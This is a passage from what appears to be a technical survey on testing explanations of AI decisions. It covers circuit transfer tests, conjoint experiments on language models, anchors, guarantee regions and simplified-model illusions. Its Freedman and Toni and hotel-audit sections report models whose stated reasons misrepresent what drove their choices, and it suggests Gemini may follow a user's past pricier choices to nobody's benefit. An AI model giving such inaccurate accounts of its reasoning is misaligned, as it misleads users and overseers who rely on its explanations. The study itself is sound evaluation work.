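These comparisons require the analyst to know which variants to compare. Rai and colleagues also tried to find the groups automatically, by clustering the examples before averaging anything. Like SpRAy, their method clusters decisions by their attributions, but these attributions belong to the network's edges instead of the pixels of an image:

1. Compute every edge's attribution for each example separately.
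2. For each example, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution, ignoring signs, and record only which edges are in the set.
3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per example and cluster them.
4. Find a circuit for each cluster in the usual way, and test it on examples from all the clusters.

When tasks were mixed, every cluster contained examples from only one task. But GPT-2 Small's two tasks produced seven clusters, so one mechanism may span several clusters, as with SpRAy.

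Results within a task were weaker. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in both directions, the clusters largely separated the two variants. Their circuits split clearly into two groups in four cases, compared with two for random clusters. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of clusters by hand within tasks, because the automatic rule typically gave ten clusters for only two or three variants. They treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, which seems right.

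Ignoring signs discards direction, as averaging absolute Shapley values does, so it can hide reversals. Rai and colleagues report similar results when they keep the signs, but they didn't design their experiments to find reversals.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Two circuits can differ greatly even when the model's behavior is the same. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subgraphs that both identify indirect objects perfectly but share only 4.1% of their edges. The circuit found also depends on the attribution method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two methods on the same models and tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), even replacing examples with equivalent ones can produce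 an entirely different circuit.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of what such differences mean. In its copying task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to produce D. The rule stayed the same while the words ranged from rare to common. The researchers ran three independent circuit searches for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control. This gave 15 circuits per model, or 75 across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

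At first, the circuits looked specialized. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by a statistically reliable 0.013 to 0.032 in every model. Transfer was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but accuracy was only 71.7% in the other direction.

Further tests, however, suggested that the edges unique to one band were useful but not specific to that band's kind of word. Bayat Makou and colleagues added these edges to those that appeared in all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the extra edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

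The circuits also shared most of their functional parts. Edges present in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of a full circuit's accuracy, but adding those present in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest, which was poor at the task anyway. Repeated searches on the same band found circuits that differed just as noticeably. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches, yet the resulting circuits performed almost equally well on each other's test data.

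Redundancy in the network can explain this. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits by removing edges one by one whenever the removal barely changed the output. If two edges carry the same information, the search can remove either one but must then keep the other. Which edge remains may depend on tiny differences between samples of words, and does not show how the model handles those words.

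To check whether the tests could have missed a real difference, the team trained small networks on a task with two known mechanisms. One cue at the start of the prompt meant that the network should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant that it should answer from a memorized table. In six of the networks, separate experiments confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall from the table depended on MLP blocks. The same procedure then found circuits that overlapped by 0.79 within a mechanism and 0.21 between mechanisms. Edges specific to one mechanism gave no benefit on the other.

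This positive control shows that the procedure can detect a stark difference, but it might miss subtler ones. In the main experiment, a circuit's advantage on its own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A second mechanism behind 1% of decisions could change accuracy by at most one point, so the test would probably miss it.

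All five models showed a small advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 points, under resample ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the ablation method, because it disappeared when they set the missing activity to zero. But zeroing left the three largest models with almost no accuracy to compare, so a small real difference remains possible.

They also found that a looser but common way of testing circuits can hide such problems, because it keeps every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search had removed. This raised the measured accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%. A test this lenient can make almost any circuit look complete, so circuits should be compared using only the edges they contain.

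### What transfer can show

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, which does not obviously require a model to compute the answer differently. Rai and colleagues changed the wording, the number of items or the position of the answer, and any of these might require a different computation. A language model could well use one mechanism for both rare and common words and another for names and letter labels.

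The two studies also measured success differently. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points in the full model, 2 in the circuit, and 0 in the model with every edge replaced. The circuit then has a faithfulness of 0.4, but it still gives the right answer, so Bayat Makou and colleagues' accuracy measure would count it as a complete success. Some of the failures Rai and colleagues reported might disappear under the accuracy measure, and measuring faithfulness might reveal some differences in the Pythia models.

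Both studies rely on transfer tests, and they interpret the results in much the same way:

| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The circuits have different edges, with no transfer test | Nothing about mechanisms |
| Each circuit works on both groups | Interchangeable routes through the network |
| Only one circuit works on both groups | A larger or better circuit, or partly shared mechanisms |
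| Neither works on the other group, in repeated searches | Different mechanisms |

Nobody has shown the last pattern in full for Rai and colleagues' seven pairs, because that would require several independent searches for each variant. The name-order variants of the indirect-object task show why the transfer test is needed. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for individual prompts cluster by whether the giver's or the recipient's name comes first, which could suggest two mechanisms. In Rai and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Small, however, the circuit from one order scored 0.55 on the other, compared with 0.59 for the dedicated circuit, and transfer failed only in the opposite direction.

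Similar circuits don't prove that there is a single mechanism either. Li and Subramani found that disabling another task's circuit reduced a model's accuracy on a task almost as much as disabling the task's own circuit, with a difference of 0.7 points under EAP-IG. Those circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, many of which the model needs for almost every task. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to each task, but they varied so much between examples that the neurons shared by at least half of the examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit.

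The analyst would apply a transfer test to a policy's exceptions by finding several circuits from ordinary decisions and several from exceptions, then testing each circuit on new decisions of both kinds. Rai and colleagues used 600 examples to find each circuit, so if exceptions are rare, the analyst would probably have to simulate the suspected condition to get enough examples.

Even a two-way failure would not by itself establish a second strategy. Llama may process "Mary" and "Person X" through different mechanisms, but it follows the same rule in both cases, which is to name the person who receives the gift. Conversely, a single mechanism can produce opposite effects. A network could compute the delivery robot's score, $2gc$, as

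$$\tfrac12\bigl[(g+c)^2 - (g-c)^2\bigr],$$

with one unit for each square. The network needs both units whether the marker is +1 or −1, so ordinary decisions and reversals would have the same circuit.

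## Testing an account of how a language model weighs attributes

An analyst can test how a language model makes decisions without looking inside it, especially if the model chooses between described options, because the analyst can write descriptions with any combination of attributes. Suppose a model chooses between two drugs based on their efficacy, safety and adherence (how reliably patients take them). To find out how the model weighs adherence, the analyst can generate hundreds of pairs of drugs with random attributes and record which drug the model chooses in each pair.

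This design is called a conjoint experiment, and researchers have long used it to study consumers and voters. Among real drugs, good adherence might go with good safety, but the experiment randomizes each attribute independently, so any systematic difference in choices as adherence varies comes from adherence itself. Unlike a human participant, a language model can answer each question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

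### The average effect and what it can hide

The usual summary of a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). According to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), it is the average change in the probability that an option is chosen when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{AMCE}_j(\ell,\ell_0)=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\bigl[\Pr(\text{chosen}\mid \ell,a)-\Pr(\text{chosen}\mid \ell_0,a)\bigr].$$

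Here $\ell$ and $\ell_0$ are two values of attribute $j$, $a$ is a combination of all the other attributes, and $\pi(a)$ is how often the experiment produces that combination. When the attributes are independent, the analyst only has to subtract the share of options with $\ell_0$ that the model chose from the share of options with $\ell$ that it chose.

The AMCE can hide reversals for the same reason that a partial dependence curve can. Suppose the model prefers good adherence in a reasonably safe drug but counts it against an unsafe one, because more patients would take something harmful:

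| Safety of the drug | Chosen with poor adherence | Chosen with good adherence | Effect of adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Medium | 45% | 55% | +10 points |
| High | 65% | 75% | +10 points |

If the three safety levels are equally common, the model chooses drugs with good and poor adherence equally often, so the AMCE is zero even though adherence affects the model's choices at every safety level. If fewer of the drugs were unsafe, the AMCE would be positive but would still not show the reversals.

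Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, test whether an attribute matters in any way. They calculate a statistic that combines the attribute's main effect with its interactions. Then they redraw the attribute at random thousands of times, keeping the choices and the other attributes fixed, and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the original. An earlier study had found no clear average effect of gender on votes for congressional candidates and concluded that voters discriminated only in presidential elections. With the new test, Ham and colleagues found that gender did matter in congressional elections. The test doesn't show where an attribute matters or in which direction, and an average effect alone can produce a positive result.

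Agreement between average effects can be misleading too. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six conjoint studies with language models in place of the human participants. The models often matched the direction of people's average effects but did less well on effects within subgroups.

### Inferred reasons and stated reasons

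*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares the reasons that language models give for their choices with the reasons that the choices suggest. Each problem offers two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The problems concern drugs, public policy or software, and the drug options are rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option is better than the other on at least one attribute, so every problem involves a trade-off.

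For each theme, Freedman and Toni generated 400 training problems and 100 test problems. They wrote four versions of each problem, combining two attribute orders with two option orders. They used four models, each with and without a "thinking" mode, and asked for three answers to each version in each of these eight settings. This gave 4,800 training answers and 1,200 test answers per theme in each setting.

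They then fitted a logistic regression to the training answers for each theme and setting:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_f\beta_f d_f.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, and $d_f$ is A's level on attribute $f$ minus B's, with low, medium and high coded as −1, 0 and 1. The constant $\beta_0$ represents any general lean towards option A. The product $\beta_f d_f$ is the attribute's contribution, positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B.

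For example, suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety, 0.6 for durability and 0.4 for adherence, with no bias towards either option. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and adherence, one level worse on safety, and equal on durability. The contributions are +1.5, +0.4, −1.0 and 0, which add up to 0.9, so the model should choose A with a probability of 71%. The inferred reason is efficacy, because it contributes most to the predicted choice.

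The regressions predicted 80.4% of the choices on test problems. A rule that weighted all attributes equally predicted 69.2%, so the fitted weights at least partly reflect the models' priorities. But when Freedman and Toni asked the models which attribute was most important, their answers matched the one inferred from the regressions only 61.0% of the time.

Close decisions account for some of this gap. The stated and inferred attributes differed 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

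To see which attribute mattered more when the two differed, Freedman and Toni ran occlusion tests on three combinations of model and theme. They either dropped an attribute from the problem or equalised it by setting it to medium for both options. Across 314 cases of disagreement, the choice changed this often:

| Test | Inferred attribute | Stated attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 59.2% | 36.0% |
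| Equalise | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The inferred attribute was therefore the better guide to what drove the choice. The percentages are harder to interpret, because some choices would have changed anyway if the model had answered again. Across the benchmark, two answers to versions of the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time.

Models that recommend hotels also give incomplete reasons. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, compared twelve models' explanations with the measured effect of each attribute on their recommendations. A hotel's position in the list influenced the recommendations, but the models mentioned it in at most 0.7% of their explanations. One model mentioned brand or chain affiliation in 55% of its explanations, although affiliation had little effect across the twelve models.

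### What the unmatched fifth can mean

The regression can mispredict a decision that is consistent with its account, and it can correctly predict one in which an attribute's effect is reversed. The 80.4% therefore doesn't measure the share of decisions for which the account holds.

Many wrong predictions are probably due to randomness. In the drug example, the model chooses B 29% of the time even if the regression is exactly right. The agreement between repeated answers gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Freedman and Toni collected twelve answers to each test problem, and pairs of these answers agreed 73.3% of the time. If the more popular option received a share $m$ of the twelve answers to every problem, the share of agreeing pairs would be

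$$\frac{12m(12m-1)+12(1-m)\,[12(1-m)-1]}{12\times 11}.$$

This equals 0.733 when $m$ is about 0.86. If some problems get more consistent answers than others, the average $m$ is lower. So a rule that always gives the same answer to the same problem could match at most about 86% of the answers. Random variation and order effects could therefore account for most of the unmatched fifth.

The regression gives each attribute one fixed sign, so a reversal can only show up as a wrong prediction, and often it doesn't cause one. If adherence counted against drug A in the example, its contribution would be −0.4 and the total would be 0.1. The model would still choose A slightly more often than B, so the regression's prediction would usually be correct even though its sign for adherence was wrong.

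In their appendix, Freedman and Toni try two alternatives to their original regression, which predicts 80.39% of choices. One behavioural model gives separate weights to one-level and two-level differences, and it predicts 80.45%. The other is a lookup table with an entry for each combination of the four differences, which allows interactions, and it predicts 80.56%.

This suggests that large interactions aren't common, but the lookup table isn't a strong test. There are 464 possible combinations of differences that involve a trade-off, so the 4,800 training answers provide only about ten per combination. Where data are scarce, the method pulls the estimates towards the additive prediction. The table also records differences rather than levels. Two equally unsafe drugs have a safety difference of zero, and so do two equally very safe ones. If adherence had opposite effects in these two cases,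 the table would average them.

A better place to look for reversals is the 13% of problems where the model's most common answer contradicts the regression. Some of these will still be close calls or order effects.

### Swapping the options

Order effects can be large. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had language models make 240 choices between two hotel rooms, with the sampling temperature at 0 to reduce randomness. They fitted a similar regression and converted each attribute's weight into money by comparing it with the weight of price. Then they swapped rooms A and B and repeated the experiment:

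| Model | Value of a harbour view, original order | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | HK$511 | HK$193 |
| GPT-4o | HK$116 | HK$365 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | HK$264 | HK$241 |

No attribute's weight changed sign in any of the three models, so the direction of the effects was more consistent than their size. The constant in Llama's regression implies that Llama would choose room A about 88% of the time if the two rooms were identical. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, always chose the first option, so any attribute weights fitted to its choices would be artefacts.

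Reusens and colleagues also found an apparent reversal when they told Gemini-3.1-Pro that the user was on a business trip, that the company was paying for everything, and that the user had chosen the more expensive room three times before. The weight of price became positive, meaning that a higher price made Gemini more likely to choose a room. Reusens and colleagues treat this as a breakdown of their method, because it makes the monetary values meaningless. But Gemini may really have favored higher prices, either because it took them as a sign of comfort or because it continued the pattern in the examples. Offering it two rooms that differ only in price, in both orders, would help settle whether the reversal is real. If Gemini chose the more expensive room, it would be following the user's past choices in a way that benefits nobody.

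### Interaction terms and repeated samples

To look for reversals in Freedman and Toni's data, an analyst could add interactions and order effects to the regression:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_f\beta_f d_f+\sum_{f<g}\gamma_{fg}\bigl(x_f^A x_g^A-x_f^B x_g^B\bigr)+\sum_f\eta_f r_f d_f.$$

Here $x_f^A$ is option A's level on attribute $f$. The coefficient $\gamma_{fg}$ measures how the weight of one attribute depends on the level of another in the same option. We set $r_f$ to 1 if attribute $f$ comes first in the description and 0 otherwise, so $\eta_f$ is the extra weight the attribute gets from coming first. The product $d_f d_g$ wouldn't work as an interaction term because it stays the same when the options swap places, while the preference for A should reverse.

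Suppose adherence has a weight of 0.4 and its interaction with safety has a weight of 0.6. Ignoring the other terms, the overall weight of adherence is $0.4-0.6=-0.2$ for a drug with low safety, 0.4 for one with medium safety and 1.0 for one with high safety. The weight becomes negative at low safety because the interaction is larger than the main weight.

Four attributes have six such interactions. Ham and colleagues also consider interactions between the two options, which would add six terms of the form $x_f^A x_g^B-x_f^B x_g^A$. These would capture, for example, a model that gives weight to a drug's adherence only when the alternative is unsafe.

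A test for interactions between attributes has to allow for their separate effects. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows this in audits of how language models treat people with different combinations of identities. A common approach compares the real data with data in which the identities have been shuffled. Shuffling removes the separate effects along with the interactions, so two separate effects that simply add up can look like an interaction. In artificial data with no interactions, this approach wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 out of 738 combinations. Rahul and colleagues instead kept the separate effects and randomly flipped the signs of whatever an additive model left unexplained, which cut the average to 0.09. On real answers from 13 models, their method flagged 3.0% of combinations on average.

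They also found that rounding answers to a questionnaire scale can create interactions. The choice of scale matters for probabilities too, because an effect that is constant in log-odds can vary in percentage points. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% by 23 points but a probability of 90% by only 6. The effect's direction in any one decision is the same on both scales, which is another reason to check signs when looking for reversals.

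Interaction terms describe groups of decisions. To learn what happens in a single decision, the analyst needs to sample the same prompt repeatedly. With three answers, an option that the model chooses 30% of the time will win a majority 22% of the time. With 30 answers, that happens less than 1% of the time. Testing an attribute's effect in one decision takes more answers, because the analyst has to compare the original prompt with an edited one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in how often the model chooses an option, the analyst needs about 385 answers to each prompt.

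Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't avoid this, because the model then mostly gives its preferred answer, however close the decision was. If the provider reveals the probabilities of possible next words, one run may be enough for a model that answers immediately. Baig and colleagues planned to use these probabilities in the hotel audit, but none of the models supplied usable ones.

### Good practice in the hotel audit

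In their main experiment, Baig and colleagues asked each model to recommend one hotel from each of 3,024 sets of five. They randomised seven hotel attributes and the list order, and varied whether the user was a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data.

Randomising the order of the hotels made it possible to measure the effect of position. Averaged across all models, hotels in later positions were 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points less likely to be recommended than the first hotel. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the advantage of coming first was about 26 points, so the average greatly understates the effect for that model.

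They also tested whether effects were negligible, since a non-significant result can simply mean that there was too little data. A note that management responds to reviews changed the probability of a recommendation by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −0.51 to 0.73). This result passed an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects beyond a chosen limit, here 1.5 points in either direction. The average effect is therefore negligible, but the note could still help poorly rated hotels and hurt highly rated ones. None of the planned interaction tests covered that possibility.

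Before the experiment, Baig and colleagues used simulations to estimate the smallest effects they would have an 80% chance of detecting. These were 1.8 to 2.9 points for individual attributes and position, but 5.4 points for the interaction between rating and number of reviews. Interactions are harder to detect because they are differences between effects. With two equally common conditions, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the average effect, so estimating the difference as precisely takes four times as much data. An experiment that measures every average effect well may therefore miss a modest reversal.

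The audit tested twelve hypotheses and used the Holm procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first that fails, to limit the risk of false positives. Ten hypotheses passed, but one shouldn't count as supported. Baig and colleagues predicted that belonging to a chain would help a hotel, but it lowered the probability of a recommendation by 1.8 points. Their test checked only whether the effect differed from zero, not its direction.

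The size of the chain effect also depended on the traveller. Belonging to a chain counted against a hotel as much as an extra $16.50 a night for the sustainability-minded couple and $5.30 for the family, but made no detectable difference for the business traveller. The business estimate was +$0.70, with a confidence interval from −$4.00 to +$5.50, so the results show an interaction but do not demonstrate a reversal.

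## How far the result extends beyond the decisions tested

A sample of decisions supports conclusions about the distribution it came from, but people usually also want to know whether an explanation holds for a new, untested decision, and whether it will still hold next winter or in another town. For a single new decision, it helps to have a region of inputs in which the explanation has passed a test, because anyone can then check whether the decision's inputs fall inside that region.

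### Anchors

An anchor is a short rule that is supposed to settle the policy's decision whatever the other features are. Its precision is the share of decisions satisfying the rule in which the policy acts as it did in the case being explained. Its coverage is the share of all decisions that satisfy the rule. The search for an anchor adds conditions from the case until the estimated precision passes a threshold the user sets. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) point out that a rule listing every feature of the case always has a precision of 1. Finding a short rule is harder, and the search isn't guaranteed to find one.

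Suppose the toy robot crosses whenever its score is positive, and a user asks for an explanation of an ordinary decision with a gap of +1 and a marker of +1. The rule "the gap is above average" covers half of all decisions with 95% precision, because it fails only when the marker is −1. Adding "and the marker is +1" raises the precision to 100% and lowers the coverage to 47.5%. But if the user asks for 90% precision, the search can stop at the shorter rule, which also covers every reversal with a long gap. The user will get a rule that includes the marker only if they ask about one of those reversals, and that rule covers 2.5% of decisions.

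Even a perfect anchor doesn't establish the direction of an effect. Suppose a robot's score for crossing falls as the gap grows but stays positive at every above-average gap. The robot would still cross at all of those gaps, so the longer rule would fit it. To check a claim about an effect, the analyst can redefine precision as the share of decisions in the region for which the claim holds.

### Consistency and sufficiency

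Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, extend the idea of precision to other kinds of explanation. They define two measures:

- Consistency is the probability that another decision with the same explanation has the same output.
- Sufficiency is the probability that another decision to which the explanation applies has the same output, even if that decision came with a different explanation.

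A classifier might label a landscape "savannah" because it contains a zebra. Sufficiency then covers every picture with a zebra, including one where the system's explanation was a baobab tree. For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision.

A high score on these measures can mean less than it seems. Shapley values have perfect consistency because they add up to the output minus a constant, so two decisions with the same values must have the same output. The toy robot's Shapley values have perfect consistency too, even though they don't show the reversals.

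Higher precision usually means lower coverage. In one of Dasgupta and colleagues' examples, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. With a precision threshold of 50%, the anchor for one farm worker applied to 7,438 people in the test data, and the model made the same prediction for 95% of them. With a threshold of 95%, the anchor applied to only 1,690 people, and the model made the same prediction for 98% of them.

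To estimate either measure from a sample, Dasgupta and colleagues take each decision in turn, find the other sampled decisions to which its explanation applies, and record the share with the same output. They then average these shares. A decision with no such companions counts as zero. The mean squared error of the estimate is at most

$$\frac{4}{n} + \Bigl(\sum_\pi p(\pi)\,e^{-(n-1)\,q(\pi)}\Bigr)^2,$$

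where $n$ is the number of decisions, $p(\pi)$ is the share of decisions that receive explanation $\pi$, and $q(\pi)$ is the share to which it applies. The first term covers sampling variation. The second covers explanations that turn up only once, about which the sample contains no evidence.

If there are $K$ equally common explanations and each applies only to the decisions that receive it, the sum is about $e^{-n/K}$. Bringing it below 1% takes about 300 decisions with 64 explanations and about 9,400 with 2,048. Dasgupta and colleagues saw the same pattern when they explained each decision tree with the tree itself, which makes the true value 1. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimate took 4,300 decisions to reach 0.9.

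If every decision has its own explanation, no sample is large enough to verify the explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explanation methods can agree on every finite sample even though one has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the other 0.5. In their test on movie reviews, a method that highlighted every word had an estimated score of 0 on both measures, although the true values were 1. Explanations can be verified this way only if the same explanation applies to more than one decision, which favors general claims over a new list of numbers for each decision.

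### Guarantee regions

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, search around a case for a box of inputs where a simple surrogate stays close to the policy. The box has a lower and an upper limit for each feature, such as −0.5 to 1.2 for a gap and 20 to 40 for vehicle speed. The surrogate is faithful at a point if its output is within a chosen tolerance of the policy's, and the box's purity is the share of its volume where the surrogate is faithful. The analyst might ask for 99% purity with 99% confidence.

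Testing a given box is easy. The program draws random points inside it and accepts the box only if the surrogate is faithful at all of them. The same calculation that gave 299 decisions at 95% confidence gives 459 points at 99% confidence, regardless of the number of features. If any point fails, the program proposes another box and tests again. Each new test adds to the chance that a bad box passes by luck, so Havasi and colleagues make each later test stricter to keep the total risk at most 1%.

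Finding the largest box is the hard part. Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, it takes an average of at least about half of $\binom{D}{\lfloor D/2\rfloor}$ evaluations for $D$ features. That is 126 for 10 features, 92,378 for 20 and 78 million for 30. To prove this, they construct many possible patterns of faithfulness that agree almost everywhere but have different largest boxes, and each evaluation can rule out only one of them.

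The method finds a large box that may not be the largest. It first finds a range for each feature separately, with the others fixed at the case's values, and then uses these ranges to limit the search as it combines the features. The box can reveal a misleading explanation. If a surrogate treats a feature as unimportant but the box is very narrow along that feature, even a small change in the feature makes the surrogate wrong.

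A box can still be less useful than its guarantee suggests. One that spans 80% of the range of each of 30 features covers only about 0.1% of the whole space. Purity is also measured by volume, so exceptions that fill 1% of the box could account for a fifth of the real decisions inside it if traffic often produces those inputs. To bound the rate of exceptions among real decisions, the analyst needs to test actual decisions that fall within the box.

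### A bound for linear explanations

Koriche and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear explanations that use at most $k$ yes-or-no features. In one of their examples, a loan applicant with an interest rate of 8% learns that low debt contributed −3 percentage points and a short credit history +11. They require the contributions to add up to the policy's exact output for the case, and call this condition anchoring.

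The guarantee concerns a neighbourhood of artificial cases in which each feature independently keeps its original value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$. A larger $\sigma$ keeps the neighbours closer to the case. At $\sigma = 1$, about 27% of the features change. The theorem connects two kinds of error, both of which average squared differences and divide by four:

- The fidelity error $F$ compares the explanation's output with the policy's output across the whole neighbourhood.
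- The relevance error $R$ compares the policy's output for the original case with its output for those neighbours that have the same total under the explanation.

Relevance is closer to what a user wants to know, because it shows how much the policy's output varies among cases that the explanation treats as equivalent. It is very hard to minimize directly, whereas fidelity is easy to estimate by sampling. Koriche and colleagues prove that

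$$R \le (1+e^{-\sigma})^k\,F.$$

With five features and $\sigma = 1$, the factor is 4.79. For the neighbours that the explanation treats as equivalent to the original case, anchoring makes its output equal to the policy's output for that case. The relevance error is therefore the fidelity error averaged over those neighbours alone. They include every neighbour in which the five features are unchanged, which has probability $0.731^5$, or 20.9%. An average over at least 20.9% of the neighbourhood can't exceed the overall average divided by 0.209, or 4.79 times that average.

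Koriche and colleagues tested this on neural networks, using ten cases from each of 16 datasets. They fitted the explanations to 5,000 sampled neighbours and then measured the fidelity error on new ones. For each method and dataset, the average error changed by at most 0.005, which shows that 5,000 neighbours were enough. However, the new neighbours came from the same artificial distribution, so the result isn't evidence about real inputs or changed conditions.

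LIME's results show why anchoring matters, meaning that an explanation must match the policy's output at the case being explained. LIME's linear explanations don't have to do this, and they failed to in all 160 cases. On a dataset about responses to cancer drugs, LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact version of Koriche and colleagues' method (0.009 against 0.020) but a higher relevance error (0.047 against 0.038). LIME's ratio of relevance error to fidelity error was 5.22, above the theorem's limit of 4.79. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to anchored explanations. For those, the ratio never exceeded 1.95.

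The bound is often too loose to be useful. On a credit-approval dataset, the fidelity error of 0.107 guarantees only that the model decides differently for at most 51% of the equivalent neighbours, while the measured figure was 0.7%. On Nomao, a larger dataset, the bound is 1.09, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1.

The neighbourhood also contains many impossible inputs. Koriche and colleagues split each numerical feature, such as age, into four bands, with a yes-or-no feature for each band, and changed these features independently. At $\sigma = 1$, about 60% of the neighbours put a person in several age bands at once or in none. Relevance also compares only cases with the same total, so an explanation can have a small relevance error and still get the direction of an effect wrong.

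### When the mix of decisions changes

All of these results depend on the distribution the decisions are drawn from. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two populations, one with mostly lower earners and one with more high earners. Among four methods, Anchors had the highest consistency in the first population (0.934) and SHAP had the highest in the second (0.885).

Some changes need only a new calculation. The less extreme robot from the stratified sample had an overall exception rate of 3.9%, based on rates of 2% and 40% for the two marker values. If it moves to a district where the marker is −1 in 20% of decisions instead of 5%, the overall rate becomes

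$$0.80 \times 0.02 + 0.20 \times 0.40 = 0.096.$$

Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each group stays the same. That rate could change if, for instance, the new district's sirens are mostly near a hospital with unusual traffic. Reweighting also can't help with a condition missing from the original sample, so the analyst has to test the explanation on new kinds of input.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

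An explanation that matches a policy almost perfectly on familiar inputs can fail on unfamiliar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small language models that had learned to close brackets in the right order. Researchers often study a network by simplifying it, for example by keeping only the few dimensions of its internal activity that vary most. Friedman and colleagues compared the simplified networks' predictions with the originals'.

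With the activity behind one layer's attention reduced to four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements it often differed from the original, which handled them almost perfectly, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated the network. Another simplification, which made each position attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, matched the original well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training. It did slightly better than the original on those, so relying on it would have led to overestimating the network.

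The gap also appeared in networks that completed computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. When they simplified one attention head that helped repeat earlier words, the network's predictions for repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time in Java but as little as 61% of the time in an unfamiliar language.

A similar problem affects the common practice of inferring what a single neuron represents from the inputs that activate it most. Friedman and colleagues cite *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a 2021 study of an early language model by Bolukbasi and colleagues, as a warning that conclusions drawn from such examples can be illusory.

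### Predicting what a network will do with new inputs

If familiar inputs can't distinguish between two rules, the network's internal activity might. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each network had to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules gave the right answer throughout training:

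- Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- Under the nesting rule, it must also never have more closing than opening brackets at any point as you read from left to right.

Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, or neither. A string such as `())(` satisfies only the counting rule, because it has equal numbers of each bracket but closes one too early. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training, but they differed widely on 1,000 strings of the new kind. Sixty-six accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, where the nesting rule requires rejecting all. Eighteen others judged the new strings by their first bracket alone, a rule they can't have used on the familiar strings because it would have got a quarter of them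 wrong.

Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the nesting rule using only familiar strings. They searched for attention heads that, on at least 80% of the relevant strings, separated positions where too many brackets had closed from all other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. Of the networks that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head, so its absence was much weaker evidence that a network would fail to reject them.

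A fairer test of the sign uses networks that played no part in the analysis. Li and colleagues measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. In random splits of the networks, the head scored 0.85, but the training settings alone (number of layers, number of heads and a penalty on large weights) scored 0.95. When the held-out networks had a combination of layers and penalty that was absent from the rest, the head scored 0.73 and the training settings scored 0.54. The head therefore carries some information that the settings don't, but far too little to rely on for a single network.

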